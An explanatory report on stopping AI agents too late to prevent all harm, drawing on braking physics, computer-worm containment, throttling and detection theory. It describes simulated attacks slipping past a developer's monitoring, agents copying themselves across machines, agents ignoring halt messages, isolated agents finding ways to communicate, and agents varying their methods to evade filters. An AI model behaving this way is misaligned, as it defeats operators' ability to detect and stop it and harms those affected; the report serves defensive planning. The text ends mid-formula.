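# Late intervention in AI systems that cannot be stopped in time

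## When an AI system cannot be stopped in time

Late intervention is action that an operator begins against a running AI system when it is too late to prevent the harm completely. The problem arises mostly with AI agents, which are AI models connected to tools that let them run code, send messages or move money as well as produce text. An agent can take several actions while a person reads one line of its log. The people responsible for it have to notice that something is wrong, decide what to do and make the stop work, and by then some or all of the damage may have happened.

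The same problem arises when a driver stops a car. The car travels some distance while the driver reacts and more while the brakes work, and better brakes shorten only the second distance. AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from loss of control through speed*, a 2024 wiki entry by Katja Grace and two colleagues, uses this comparison to argue that AI could speed up events until people have no meaningful control over them, which could threaten humanity's survival. One of the objections listed in the entry, which also applies to smaller cases, is that AI will probably speed up the detection of risks and the response to them too. A system's speed alone is therefore little guide to whether it can be stopped in time, and an operator has to compare it with the speed of the response.

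### The parts of the stopping time

The stopping time runs from the first sign of trouble to the end of the system's effects. It consists of detection, decision, execution and run-down.

Detection lasts from the first sign until a person or an automatic monitor recognises it as trouble. The sign may be an odd entry in a log that nobody reads for an hour. OpenAI runs a monitor over the coding agents it uses internally. According to the technology news site SecurityBrief New Zealand, the monitor reviews each interaction within 30 minutes after it ends and alerts staff to suspicious cases. An alert that arrives after a session has ended can start an investigation, but it is too late to stop anything the agent did in that session. A faster monitor could eventually check actions before the agent takes them.

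Some trouble goes undetected. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) reports a test that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, ran on its own monitoring. Across ten trials, 20 of the 40 simulated attacks got past the monitoring every time, and it caught only 8 every time. Anthropic designed the attacks for the test, so the figures don't measure how much the monitoring misses in ordinary use. They do show that the time taken to stop a system can have no upper limit, since nobody decides to stop a system that nobody suspects. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a legal study of how institutions halt dangerous machines, describes a less clear case, in which an assistant drifts away from its task one reasonable step at a time. No single step warrants a stop, and deciding which step was the first sign is a matter of judgement.

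The decision stage lasts from recognizing a problem to ordering action. Somebody has to judge whether the alert is real, find a person with the authority to stop the system and weigh the consequences of stopping it. This can take a long time even when the system is easy to stop. Perez recounts an accident at a station near Boston in February 2026, when a man fell at the bottom of an escalator and his clothing caught in the steps. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes without pressing the marked stop button. With an AI agent, authority is also divided among the developer of the model, the company that deploys it and the firm that runs the servers, each of which can stop only part of the system.

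Execution lasts from the stop order until the system no longer starts new actions. For an agent, this may mean ending a program on a server or waiting for a changed setting to reach every machine. If the stop is only a message to the agent, execution depends on whether the agent complies. *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?* (2026) measures this compliance in an experiment that gives an agent a harmless health check to run on a server, sends a halt after its first or second command, and counts the commands it runs afterwards. But operators need not rely on compliance. Perez points out that a model asked to send an email produces only a request, and a conventional program that holds the email account sends the message. An operator who controls that program can close the account or cut the connection, whatever the model produces.

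Run-down is the activity that continues after the stop command. It includes jobs already in a queue, instructions that other systems have already received, and copies of the agent that the operator missed. Logan Kelly, writing for the software vendor Waxell, gives the typical cases: requests already sent to other services and writes already sent to a database will complete, and any agents that the halted agent started have their own sessions and access. Waxell has an interest in making ordinary kill switches look inadequate, but these points are basic facts about networked software.

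### Stopping time against available time

The available time runs from the same first sign of trouble to the harm in question. An operator can prevent that harm outright only if

detection + decision + execution + run-down < available time.

Suppose that a fraudulent payment will leave a company's account 20 minutes after the first odd log entry. A stopping time of 15 minutes would save the money, but an hour would be too long. A switch that works within a second doesn't help if nobody looks at the log during those 20 minutes. Run-down counts toward the stopping time only if the leftover activity includes the harm at issue. Queued jobs that clean up temporary files, for example, can keep running without adding to it.

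Engineers who build agents have begun to use the comparison. The tianpan.co blog post *the kill switch with a latency budget your incident never met* (2026) uses "blast time" for roughly what this report calls the available time. It advises teams to work out the blast time for every feature, then install the cheapest stop that takes effect sooner. A slow stop can be enough for an agent that processes a batch of records overnight, but probably not for one that deals with live customers and writes to outside systems. Read narrowly, the advice covers only the time a stop takes to execute, so a team could follow it by installing a two-second switch and still use the switch an hour late. To avoid that delay, the post recommends letting action counts, error rates or spending per session trigger the switch, without waiting for a person to notice.

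The idea itself is older than AI agents. Winn Schwartau (1999), in *Time Based Security*, applied it to computer networks, a year after a journal article on the same subject. His rule is

P > D + R,

where P is protection time (how long a barrier holds against an attacker), D is detection time and R is reaction time. A safe that takes a burglar half an hour to open is good protection if the alarm and the police together need ten minutes, and poor protection if they need forty. For networks, though, Schwartau thought that nobody could measure P with any confidence, and he advised setting it to zero. D + R then becomes the exposure time, E, during which an intruder can do as he likes.

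In his worked case, the detector needs 10 seconds, notifying the staff takes 2 minutes, the person notified needs 5 minutes to get somewhere he can act, and the repair takes 2 more. The total exposure is 9 minutes and 10 seconds, and the company must ask how much damage it could suffer in that time. He considered these figures generous. He noted that notification alone can take up to 64 hours, the time from 5 p.m. on a Friday to 9 a.m. on the following Monday.

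Setting P to zero arguably suits an AI agent better than it suits a network. An intruder has to break in, whereas the operator has given the agent its permissions, and no barrier delays it from doing anything those permissions cover. The older formula needs two additions. It ends when somebody has fixed the problem, so it has no term for run-down. It also has no separate term for decision, because Schwartau wanted companies to agree beforehand that under a given condition the administrator takes a given action and calls management afterwards. He had seen firms without such a policy almost come to a standstill during an attack. Few would now dispute his advice, but it works only if someone can list the conditions in advance, and an agent that drifts in small steps may never meet any of them.

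### Stopping distance

Stopping distance is what the system does during the stopping time. Suppose an agent performs two actions a second. Its operators need 5 minutes to detect a problem, 30 to decide and 10 to execute the stop, and the run-down, when leftover work finishes, lasts another 15. The stopping time is an hour, so the stopping distance is 7,200 actions: 600 during detection, 3,600 during the decision, 1,200 during execution and 1,800 during the run-down.

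Two actions a second is a reasonable assumption. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes how a group that the company believes was sponsored by the Chinese state used Anthropic's coding agent to attack roughly thirty organisations. At the peak of the attack, the AI made thousands of requests, often several per second.

In the example, most of the distance builds up before anyone presses the switch. A switch that worked instantly would prevent only 1,200 of the 7,200 actions, while cutting the deliberation from 30 minutes to 5 would prevent 3,000. These figures assume a constant pace, though the run-down in particular may be much slower than normal work.

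A count of actions is also a crude measure of harm. Most of the 7,200 actions might be harmless file reads, while a single bank transfer could empty an account. In *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics*, a study of the particle collider at CERN, Sakharov (2026) argues that the total energy stored in a machine is not enough to judge how severe a failure would be, because severity also depends on how fast the energy can escape and how much of it reaches the thing at risk. For an agent, the corresponding quantities are its pace and its permissions. It therefore makes sense to measure the distance in units of the harm. The unit is money if an agent is selling off an investment portfolio faster than the owner can read the confirmations, and copies or machines if it is copying itself or breaking into computers.

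### One agent, a fleet, a model with many customers

A single agent is the easiest kind of AI system to stop. It usually runs as one program under one set of credentials (the passwords and digital keys that give it access to accounts and services), and its operator usually knows where the program is. Stopping it can still be hard, mostly because it acts quickly and takes time to wind down.

A fleet is a large number of agents running at once, often started by other software. To halt a fleet, the operator must not only act quickly but also have a complete list of its agents, because any agent missing from the list will keep running. If the agents can pass work to one another, halting most of them may not end the task. The operator may also be wrong about whether the agents can communicate. In July 2026, some 1,200 agents that OpenAI meant to keep isolated found a way to communicate during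 a test that led to an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

When a model serves many customers, it acts inside their programs, and nearly all of them are doing nothing dangerous. The provider can look for the harmful accounts or stop everyone, and Anthropic has done both. During the espionage campaign, it spent ten days mapping the operation and banned accounts as it identified them, which left some of the attackers' accounts open during the search. In June 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered it to bar foreign nationals from two of its models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. According to Perez, Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone, including all the harmless users. Fable 5 did not return worldwide until 1 July. Deciding whether to stop a model is also harder at this scale. The government pointed to a known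 way around the models' safeguards, Anthropic replied that the method was narrow and that no one had shown any harm, and the two sides disagreed about who should make the final decision.

### What an operator can do

Halting a system means ending all of its activity. Most people mean this by a "kill switch", though products sold under that name may work differently. MuleSoft, a Salesforce company, has developed an "Agent Kill Switch" that, according to Axios, targets the resources agents need.

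Throttling a system means slowing it down, or capping how much it may do in a given time, without halting it. If the operators in the example above had limited their agent to one action every ten seconds while they deliberated, it would have performed 180 actions in that half-hour instead of 3,600.

Isolation cuts a system's network connections or access to tools, though the system may still be running. Revocation cancels the credentials and permissions through which it acts. The two overlap, but isolation works only on the copies an operator can find. Cancelling a key makes it useless to every copy that depends on it, including copies nobody has found, but doesn't affect a copy with a different key. Revocation also matters after a successful halt because, as Kelly notes, a terminated agent's keys remain valid until somebody cancels them.

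Rollback is the only one of these measures that reverses what the system has already done, for instance by restoring deleted files from a backup. But unwinding a completed trade is slow, costly and incomplete, according to Perez, and rollback cannot help once someone has read a secret.

Warning means telling those who may be harmed, so that they can change their passwords, disconnect their machines or refuse a payment. It requires no control over the AI system. Anthropic notified affected organisations during the ten days when it was still working out how far the espionage campaign extended.

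An operator who has run out of time can still take any of these actions, but it is less clear whether to act once full prevention is impossible, and which action to choose. If the harm was a single payment and the money has gone, a halt may only do further harm, and halting a public model affects a great many people. If thousands more payments are still to come, most of the loss may lie ahead. An abrupt halt can itself do damage, as it can in a chemical plant where the running process keeps heat and pressure in check. A throttle that spares the harmless users also lets the harmful activity continue at a lower rate.

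## How much harm a late stop can still prevent

A driver who brakes too late to avoid an obstacle still hits it more slowly than one who doesn't brake at all. The physics of braking gives the size of the benefit. Suppose that a car is moving at speed v when an obstacle appears at distance d, that the driver takes time t to react, and that the brakes then slow the car at rate a. In that case

impact speed² = v² − 2a(d − vt).

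The car covers vt metres at full speed while the driver reacts. That leaves d − vt metres for braking, and each metre of braking reduces the square of the speed by 2a. If the right-hand side is negative, the car stops before reaching the obstacle.

A car travelling at 20 metres per second (72 km/h), with brakes that slow it at 8 m/s² and a driver who reacts in one second, needs 45 metres to stop. It covers 20 metres during the reaction and 25 under braking, so it will hit an obstacle 35 metres away. The formula gives 400 − 16 × 15 = 160 for the square of the impact speed, so the car hits at 12.6 m/s. Because kinetic energy is proportional to the square of speed, the car has 40% of its original energy when it hits. The benefit to a pedestrian may be larger than the fall in speed suggests, because the risk of injury climbs steeply with impact speed, as the road-safety charity Brake points out.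 Weaker brakes would still reduce the harm, but by less. Science in School's *Look out! The physics of road safety*, a lesson on reconstructing crashes, uses test results of 6.80 and 7.01 m/s². At the lower figure, the same car would hit at 14 m/s with 49% of its original energy.

The simpler formula for braking distance, v²/(2a), leaves out reaction time. In slides for a computing course, Lumetta and Roy Choudhury (2022) apply it to a car travelling at 13 m/s and get 10 metres, stating that they assume an instantaneous reaction. A one-second reaction would add 13 metres and more than double the stopping distance.

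Varying the reaction time in the 35-metre example produces a harm curve, a plot of total harm against the time at which someone stops the system. A driver who reacts within half a second stops in time. After that, each further tenth of a second adds 8% of the car's original energy to the impact. By 1.75 seconds the car has reached the obstacle, and braking makes no difference. There are therefore 1.25 seconds in which the driver can no longer prevent the crash but can still make it less severe. Automatic emergency brakes are useful partly because they can act within that interval. The Federal Highway Administration's *Precursor Systems Analyses of Automated Highway Systems* (1996) simulated collisions among self-driving cars in close formation and examined how far last-moment braking reduced the severity of unavoidable collisions.

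### Four shapes of harm

A crash does its damage at one moment, while an AI agent often does its damage bit by bit. Let H(T) be the total harm if the system's effects end at time T, and H(∞) the total if nobody ever intervenes. A stop is then worth

H(∞) − H(T).

Stopping a system prevents only the harm that would have occurred after T, the time when the system's effects end. A long run-down therefore reduces the benefit of stopping. An operator can't tell from the size of past losses how much can still be saved, which may be a great deal or nothing.

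In the simplest case, harm accumulates at a constant rate. Suppose an accounts agent starts paying a queue of 300 forged invoices, each for $500, at one a minute. If nobody stops it, it will pay out $150,000 in five hours. Halting it after one hour saves $120,000, and halting it after four hours saves $30,000. Each minute of delay costs $500, however long the operator has already waited, so a late halt still saves the value of every invoice left in the queue.

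Harm accelerates when each success helps produce the next. Suppose an agent breaks into a machine and copies itself there, and every copy does the same, so that the number of compromised machines doubles every 10 minutes. One machine becomes 2 after 10 minutes, 4 after 20, 64 after 60 and 128 after 70. Delaying the halt from minute 10 to minute 20 therefore adds 2 compromised machines, while the same delay at minute 60 adds 64. An operator has more reason to hurry after an hour than after 10 minutes, as long as there are still machines to reach.

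Eventually there won't be, and the harm saturates. Epidemiologists have a standard equation for this, which researchers on computer worms (programs that copy themselves from machine to machine without human help) have borrowed:

di/dt = βi(1 − i).

Here i is the share of vulnerable machines that the worm has infected, and β is the contact rate, the number of vulnerable machines that one infected machine reaches per unit of time. The spread is nearly exponential while i is small. The worm infects machines fastest when i is one half, then slows as more of its attempts reach machines that are already infected. In this model, growing from 10% to 90% of the targets takes about 6.3 times the initial doubling time. If that doubling time is 10 minutes, the growth takes about an hour, and stopping the worm then saves at most a tenth of the machines. Harm can also saturate without any spreading. An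 agent that sends a scam message to all 2,000 customers of a shop is finished once it has messaged the last one.

The harm can also be all-or-nothing, as when an agent posts a company's private signing key on a public web page. A halt even one second after the post is too late to prevent the leak. But an operator seldom knows when the leak will come. If it is equally likely at any moment in the next hour, a halt after 30 minutes has an even chance of preventing it, and the expected harm rises steadily the longer the operator waits. The company cannot make a leaked key secret again, but most of the damage comes when someone uses the key, and revoking it can still prevent that.

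### A late halt against an early throttle

A throttle can start automatically, and so sooner than a halt, which usually requires a person's decision. This is partly because a mistaken throttle tends to do less damage than a mistaken halt. The two come closest to being real alternatives when harm accelerates.

If the agent that doubles every 10 minutes is halted at minute 60, it has already reached 64 times its starting number. Suppose instead that an automatic throttle takes effect at minute 10 and cuts the growth rate to a quarter, so that each further doubling takes 40 minutes. The agent goes through one doubling before the throttle starts and 1.25 more in the next 50 minutes. After these 2.25 doublings, the number at minute 60 is about 4.8 (2^2.25) times the starting number.

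| Action | Minute 60 | Minute 120 | Minute 210 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64 | 4,096 | about 2 million |
| Halt at minute 60 | 64 | 64 | 64 |
| Throttle at minute 10 | 4.8 | 13.5 | 64 |
| Throttle at minute 10, halt at minute 60 | 4.8 | 4.8 | 4.8 |

Ending the comparison at minute 60 favours the throttle, because the throttled spread keeps growing and by minute 210 has done as much damage as the late halt allowed. The throttle alone therefore gives the operator two and a half more hours to find and halt every copy, but it is a poor substitute for halting them. Its advantage also depends heavily on an early start. The same throttle applied at minute 50 would leave 38 times the starting number at minute 60, whereas a weaker throttle that only halves the growth rate would leave 11 times if it started at minute 10.

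A late halt does worse when the number of targets is limited. Suppose there are only 40 vulnerable machines, and the copies share a list so that they never try the same machine twice. They compromise all 40 by minute 53, so a halt at minute 60 saves none. With the throttle, 35 are still untouched at minute 60. The gap is smaller if the copies choose at random from the 40 and waste attempts on machines they already hold. The epidemic equation then gives about 25 compromised machines at minute 60, so the halt saves about 15, while the throttle limits the number compromised to between four and five.

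Drivers also benefit from a lower speed at the start. In a comparison from the Queensland Government's *Stopping distances*, two cars brake hard at the same point, one from 60 km/h and one from 67. Where the slower car stops, the faster one is still doing 30 km/h and would hit an obstacle there at that speed. This matches the braking formula, since 67² − 60² is 889, whose square root is just under 30.

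### How fast the worms spread

Computer worms are the best-documented case of software that spreads faster than people can respond. On 25 January 2003, a worm called Slammer, or Sapphire, began attacking machines running Microsoft's SQL Server database software. Microsoft had released a patch for the flaw the previous year, but many machines didn't have it. *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) estimated that the number of infected machines doubled every 8.5 seconds in the first minute, give or take a second. For Code Red, a worm that infected some 360,000 machines in July 2001, the number doubled about every 37 minutes. Slammer infected more than 90% of the vulnerable machines within 10 minutes, and at least 75,000 in all.

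The researchers estimated these figures indirectly. Slammer tried internet addresses at random, so they could count the attempts that reached networks they were watching and scale up to the whole internet. Their best early data came from an unused network at the University of Wisconsin, where any incoming traffic was suspect, but a data collection fault ended that record after about 2 minutes and 40 seconds. Errors in the worm's random-number generator also prevented an exact count of victims, so the total is a minimum. The finding that the spread was almost over within minutes doesn't depend on the exact total.

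Slammer also slowed its own spread. After about three minutes, its copies were together making over 55 million infection attempts a second, and parts of the network had no capacity left for more. The spread therefore levelled off because both new victims and bandwidth were running short.

Within an hour, many sites had blocked the type of traffic that the Slammer worm used, which was a quick response by ordinary standards. Slammer was easy to block because it was easy to recognise and used a port (a numbered channel for network traffic) that carried little else of importance. *Inside the Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) reports that the blocking still did nothing to limit the spread, because it began long after almost every vulnerable machine had been infected.

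Filtering Slammer's traffic came too late to limit the number of infections, which had flattened within ten minutes, but it did reduce the congestion, which continued for hours. Slammer carried no destructive code, and most of the disruption came from the volume of its traffic, which cut off whole sites and contributed to failures of cash machines and of data-entry terminals at an emergency call centre. Infected machines kept sending that traffic until somebody stopped them. A quieter worm would not have given defenders even this chance to reduce the harm. If Slammer had stopped sending after ten minutes, Moore and colleagues thought, defenders would probably have needed hours or days to work out what had happened, and might never have found many of the infected machines.

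### How fast containment has to react

Moore, Shannon and colleagues had already used a simulation, in *Internet Quarantine*, to study what reaction time would have been short enough. They modelled a worm like Code Red, with 360,000 vulnerable machines scattered among the 2³² (about 4.3 billion) possible internet addresses, and each infected machine trying 10 random addresses a second. They counted containment as fully effective if no more than 1% of the vulnerable machines were infected after 24 hours, which they took as the least time in which specialists could develop and distribute a cure. But in the actual Code Red outbreak, it took sixteen days to fix the flaw on most machines.

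They ran each case at least 100 times and reported the 95th percentile, a result that only one outbreak in twenty would exceed. The choice matters because chance differences early in an outbreak grow as the worm spreads, so a defence designed for the average outbreak would regularly fail. After four hours without containment, the worm had infected 55% of the machines on average, but 80% at the 95th percentile.

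The researchers compared two ways of blocking the worm, and assumed at first that every machine on the internet took part in the blocking. Blacklisting blocks all traffic from addresses known to be infected, so the defenders have to identify each new victim separately. Blacklisting worked only if the reaction time, from infection to block, was under 20 minutes. Content filtering blocks any traffic that contains the worm's code, so a single detection protects against every copy. Content filtering worked with reaction times of up to two hours.

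Simple arithmetic accounts for the 20 minutes. The contact rate is

β = attempts per second × vulnerable machines ÷ 2³².

With 10 attempts a second and 360,000 vulnerable machines, an infected machine needs about 20 minutes to find its first victim. If defenders cut it off sooner, each infected machine causes less than one new infection on average, and the outbreak dies out. If they take longer, each causes more than one, and blacklisting only delays the spread. Given unlimited time, the simulated worm reached every vulnerable machine. Slammer averaged about 4,000 attempts a second from each machine in its early phase and had about 75,000 victims, so by the same calculation defenders would have had about 14 seconds to cut off each machine.

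In simulations of a worm making 100 attempts a second, defenders had to start blacklisting within 3 minutes, or filtering within 18, to keep infections to 10%. At 1,000 attempts a second, even filtering had to start within about 2 minutes. These limits rule out most defences that require a person to decide first.

A fast reaction was not enough once the researchers stopped assuming that everyone took part. With a two-hour reaction time and filters at the edge of three-quarters of customer networks, the Code Red-like worm still infected over a quarter of vulnerable machines. Filters at the 40 best-connected internet providers, whose routers also carry other networks' traffic, kept the figure below 5%. Against a worm making 100 attempts a second, even filters at the 100 best-connected providers could not keep infections below 18%. Those filters reacted in under a second and covered 99.7% of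 the routes between networks, but the worm spread through the remaining routes. An operator with an incomplete list of its AI agents has a similar gap in coverage, and a faster switch would not stop the agents missing from the list.

### What throttling did to a worm

*Throttling Viruses* (Williamson, 2002) proposes slowing computer worms at their source. A normal computer mostly connects to machines it has contacted recently, while an infected one contacts as many new machines as it can. Limiting connections to new machines should therefore slow the worm while barely affecting ordinary use.

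*Implementing and testing a virus throttle* (Twycross and Williamson, 2003) describes a throttle that let through about one new contact per second, made the rest wait, and cut off all new connections once 100 were waiting. Faster worms reached that limit sooner, so the throttle stopped them sooner. In tests with real worms in a sealed laboratory, it stopped an infected machine from spreading Nimda, a fast worm of 2001, in a quarter of a second, and Slammer in 0.02 seconds. It took over five seconds to stop a test program that attempted 20 connections a second, and five connections got through first.

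The throttle did less well in the network experiment, where it slowed the worm only when most machines had it. The researchers released Nimda among 16 vulnerable machines, varied how many had the throttle, and repeated each run 10 times. Without throttles, the worm took just over 20 minutes to reach all 16. With throttles on a quarter or half of the machines, it was no slower, and the average time fell slightly. With throttles on three-quarters, it reached only about half the machines in the same time and had not reached all of them after 70 minutes. With throttles on every machine, it didn't spread at all.

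The worm's traffic fell by about a quarter when a quarter of the machines had throttles, and by more than half when half did. Partial coverage thus reduced congestion roughly in proportion but did not reduce the number of infected machines. In a network of only sixteen machines, a few unprotected ones can quickly infect all the others, so the exact thresholds may not hold in a larger one. The general pattern agrees with the *Internet Quarantine* simulations.

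Moore and colleagues expected Williamson's throttle to slow a worm by up to a factor of ten if everyone installed it, though the worm would still grow exponentially. Williamson similarly described the throttle as a way to contain a virus until slower and more definite measures are ready.

### Where an AI agent departs from the worm model

The worm equation treats every machine as equally valuable, but an agent may be able to read file names and go to the most valuable target first. Suppose it has access to 40 databases and starts with the one that holds everybody's medical records. If the operator stops it after five, the halt looks early by count, but most of the harm may already have happened. To account for worms that choose their targets, Moore and colleagues raised the contact rate, which captures faster spread but not differences in value.

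Content filtering depends on the worm's code staying the same. If every copy differed, defenders would need a new signature for each infected machine, and filtering would work no better than blacklisting. In the Code Red simulation, that would cut the time defenders have to react from two hours to 20 minutes. An agent that can write programs might vary its method this way even if nobody planned it. Banning accounts one at a time, as Anthropic did during the espionage campaign of 2025, has the same weakness as blacklisting, because defenders have to find every account.

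Williamson's throttle also relied on a clear difference between normal and harmful behaviour. An AI agent may contact hundreds of unfamiliar websites in a few minutes as part of its normal work, so a tight limit would obstruct it. The 2003 throttle would not delay a harmful agent that made only one new contact per second, though at that rate the agent would spread more slowly and give its operators more time to notice.

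The Slammer worm was 376 bytes long and ran entirely on the machines it infected, so nobody could switch it off from one place. But an agent that relies on a hosted model has to call the provider's servers at every step. If the provider cuts off access, all the copies lose the ability to plan further actions, including copies that nobody has found. This advantage disappears if the agent can run a model on hardware outside the provider's control. Even then, a capable model is a very large file that needs powerful machines, which should make it slower to copy than a worm and limit where it can run.

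Finally, the simulated worms kept the same contact rate whatever the defenders did. But an agent might respond to a throttle by looking for another route, or by doing the most important part of its task first. Either would make the throttle less useful, and the second could make the worst harm happen sooner. The calculation with 4.8 copies assumes that neither happens.

### When late action still reduces harm

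A late stop reduces harm only if harm is still accumulating when the stop takes effect, which may be well after someone orders it. Filters against the Slammer worm were in place within an hour, but the number of infections had been flat for most of that time. If harm accumulates steadily, a stop can prevent further harm until the money or the queue runs out. If harm is accelerating, stopping a minute sooner prevents more harm the longer the operator has waited, until targets become scarce. After an all-or-nothing harm has occurred, a stop can prevent only its consequences.

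The action must also reach enough of the system. Partial action works tolerably well against steady harm, as the fall in Nimda's traffic shows. Against something that spreads, the parts that the operator misses can rebuild the rest. Slowing the spread only delays the loss unless a halt or a repair follows in the time gained.

A late stop still has to prevent more harm than it causes. The Slammer worm used a port that most sites could block with little disruption. Moore and colleagues warned that if it had used a port that carries web pages or domain-name lookups, blocking the worm could have done more damage than leaving it alone.

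## Deciding to act on incomplete evidence

An operator who suspects a system of doing harm can usually learn more by waiting. Another hour of logs may show whether an agent's odd payments are fraud or a mislabelled batch of refunds. But if they are fraud, the agent keeps making them during that hour, and halting it afterwards prevents less of the loss.

### The action threshold

Let p be the probability that the system is doing harm, B the harm that acting now would avert if it is, and C the cost of the action. The operator pays C whether or not the suspicion is right, and gains B only if it is. Acting therefore gains pB − C on average compared with doing nothing, so the operator should act if

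p × B > C,

which is the same as acting when p exceeds C/B. A farmer can use this ratio to decide whether a forecast chance of frost justifies covering a crop.

Suppose that halting an agent costs $10,000 in lost work and would avert $1,000,000 of damage if the agent is harmful. Halting is then worthwhile if the probability that the agent is harmful exceeds 1%. An hour later, most of the damage has happened and a halt would avert only $50,000, so the threshold is 20%. If evidence gathered during that hour raised the operator's estimate of the probability from 5% to 15%, the operator had good reason to halt the agent at the start but no longer does.

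Certainty would not have been worth waiting for either. If the chance that the agent is harmful is 5%, halting it immediately gains $40,000 on average. If the operator instead spends an hour finding out for sure, and halts the agent only if it is harmful, the operator gains $40,000 in one case out of twenty, or $2,000 on average. Waiting would be better only if the hour reduced B by less than $190,000.

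The rule compares average losses, so it treats a certain loss of $10,000 as equal to a 1% chance of losing $1,000,000. An operator that would go bankrupt from the larger loss should act at a lower probability. The operator also needs a realistic estimate of p, which may be low even after an alert from a good monitor. If one run in a thousand is harmful, and the monitor flags 90% of harmful runs and 1% of harmless ones, a flagged run has about an 8% chance of being harmful. In the earlier example, that probability is high enough to justify halting the run at the start, but not an hour later.

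When B was large, regulators have acted despite being far from certain. China grounded the Boeing 737 MAX on 11 March 2019, after the model's second crash. European regulators followed on 12 March and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) on 13 March. Perez points out that the FAA acted on preliminary evidence, before anyone had established a cause.

### What acting would change

B is the difference that acting makes, and a monitor that scores how badly a run is going doesn't measure it. Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration Is Not Control*, tested this on ALFWorld, a simulation of household tasks. They replayed each agent's run to a chosen point and tried three options: letting the agent continue, handing the task to an expert, and quitting. Where the predicted risk of failure was above 0.7, the best option was to hand over in 46% of cases and to quit in 48%. The two kinds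 of case were mixed together along the risk scale, so no cut-off could separate them. Recalibrating one confidence score to make its probabilities more accurate cut its average error from 0.463 to 0.006, but decisions based on it were no better.

The researchers then trained a controller on what the interventions had achieved. On 300 new tasks, this controller handed over to a stronger model less often than one triggered by failure risk (35% of runs against 48%) and succeeded more often (45% against 37%). The advantage was small on two sets of reasoning questions. A failed household chore is very different from a harmful act, so these percentages may not apply to dangerous agents. But an operator could easily make the same mistake by halting the most alarming run first even though its damage is already done.

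*PASTABench* (2026), a test for agent monitors, marks the turn in each simulated run where the first sign of risk appears and the turn where continuing would lead to irreversible harm. After the second turn, p may be close to one, but B has fallen sharply.

### What a reversible pause is worth

A cheaper action is worth taking at a lower probability of harm. An hour into the example, a full halt costs $10,000 and is worthwhile only if the probability that the agent is harmful is above 20%. A pause that costs $500 and prevents the remaining $50,000 of damage is worthwhile above 1%. If a harmful agent must still be halted after the pause, at the full $10,000, the threshold for pausing rises to 1.25%.

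Most pauses at such a low probability will be false stops, which interrupt a system that was doing nothing dangerous. At exactly 1%, the operator spends $50,000 on a hundred pauses to prevent one $50,000 loss. The pause must also stay cheap. At $500 an hour, a pause that nobody investigates for fourteen hours costs $7,000, most of the cost of a halt. The pause must also be reversible in practice, which it isn't if the agent misses a filing deadline while paused.

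Designers of agent monitors have started to provide such intermediate actions. *DreamGuard* (2026) describes a monitor that checks each action before the agent takes it and can pass, block or hold it. The monitor holds an action when the evidence is weak or when the risk has built up over several steps. *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026) recommends first asking the user to clarify, then requiring extra confirmations, then switching to a more conservative model, and ending the session only if the risk persists.

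How much a pause disrupts a run has to be measured for each system. *Learn then Bet* (2026) describes monitors that guarantee a limit on false interventions, but notes that the guarantee doesn't cover an intervention's effect on the run.

### Speed against false alarms

A monitor that raises the alarm on slight evidence is quick but often wrong. *RESCUE* (2026), a study of monitors for robots, calculates how often a monitor can raise false alarms before it is worse than having no monitor. The break-even rate is the loss avoided by ending attempts that would fail, divided by the extra loss from a false alarm, which includes resetting the robot and starting again.

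The theory of quickest change detection gives the best possible trade-off between detecting a change quickly and avoiding false alarms. It considers a series of observations whose pattern changes at an unknown moment, such as the actions of an agent that starts to misbehave. The standard method is CUSUM (cumulative sum). For each observation, the monitor calculates how many times more likely it is under harmful behaviour than under normal behaviour, and adds the logarithm of that ratio to a running total. The total therefore tends to rise when behaviour is harmful and fall when it is normal. The monitor resets the total to zero if it would become negative, and raises the alarm when it reaches a set level.

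*Beyond boundaries* (2024), a review of the statistician Gary Lorden's work, describes his 1971 result that CUSUM comes as close as any method can to the shortest worst-case delay when false alarms are rare. That delay is roughly

ln(γ) / I,

where γ is the average number of observations between false alarms and I is the information per observation, the average amount that each harmful observation adds to the total. To keep false alarms γ observations apart, the alarm level has to be about ln(γ), and the total climbs towards it by I at a time. With γ = 10,000 and I = 0.5, the delay is about 18 observations.

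Because the delay grows with the logarithm of γ, making false alarms much rarer adds little delay. For an agent that takes two actions a second, γ = 10,000 means a delay of 9 seconds but a false alarm every 83 minutes, which few operators would tolerate. Reducing this to one false alarm a month requires a γ of about 5.2 million, which raises the delay to only 31 observations, or about 15 seconds. A fleet of 1,000 such agents could raise just one false alarm a month in total with a delay of about 22 seconds per agent.

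The information per observation, I, matters far more. If it fell from 0.5 to 0.01, these delays would each be fifty times longer. An agent that drifts in small, reasonable steps gives almost no information at first, so even an excellent monitor would catch it late. A cheap pause is most useful in such cases. An operator can afford twenty times as many false pauses at $500 as false halts at $10,000, so it can divide γ by twenty. This brings the alarm forward by ln(20)/I observations, which is 6 if I is 0.5 and about 300 if I is 0.01.

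Actual monitors do much worse than the formula. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (Itkin, 2026) applied the formula to detecting when a language model starts making things up. With one false alarm per 100 tokens (words or pieces of words), the shortest possible delay was about 1.3 tokens. The paper's learned detector took 11 to 13 tokens when it caught a hallucination, but it missed more than two-thirds of hallucinations, and counting the misses raised the delay to between 56 and 66 tokens. The detector fell short of the formula mainly because its score captured less than a quarter of the information in the data.

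Some monitors seem fast only because nobody has controlled their false alarms. *Who Drifted* (2026) examined the common practice of checking AI evaluations by repeating an ordinary statistical test after every observation without correcting for the repetition. On the two datasets, the test raised alarms in 67% and 75% of the series in which nothing had changed. Some of its apparent successes also came before the change.

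Some evidence also favours waiting. *Last Step Matters* (2026) found that an agent's uncertainty partway through a long task was a poor guide to whether it would fail. Letting the agent finish, and restarting it if its final confidence was low, worked better than making it stop and reconsider along the way. This held for both models and all three sets of tasks in the study. But an operator can wait for the final answer only if a wrong one can be thrown away, which is not the case when the agent sends payments as it works.

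### When repeated correction makes things worse

An operator may prefer to throttle a system and keep adjusting the limit as reports come in. If the reports are late, the adjustments can make the problem worse. A simple model shows why. Let x be the amount by which a system's activity exceeds the intended level, g the rate at which the excess grows if left alone, k the strength of the correction, and τ the delay before the correction takes effect. Then

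x′(t) = gx(t) − kx(t − τ).

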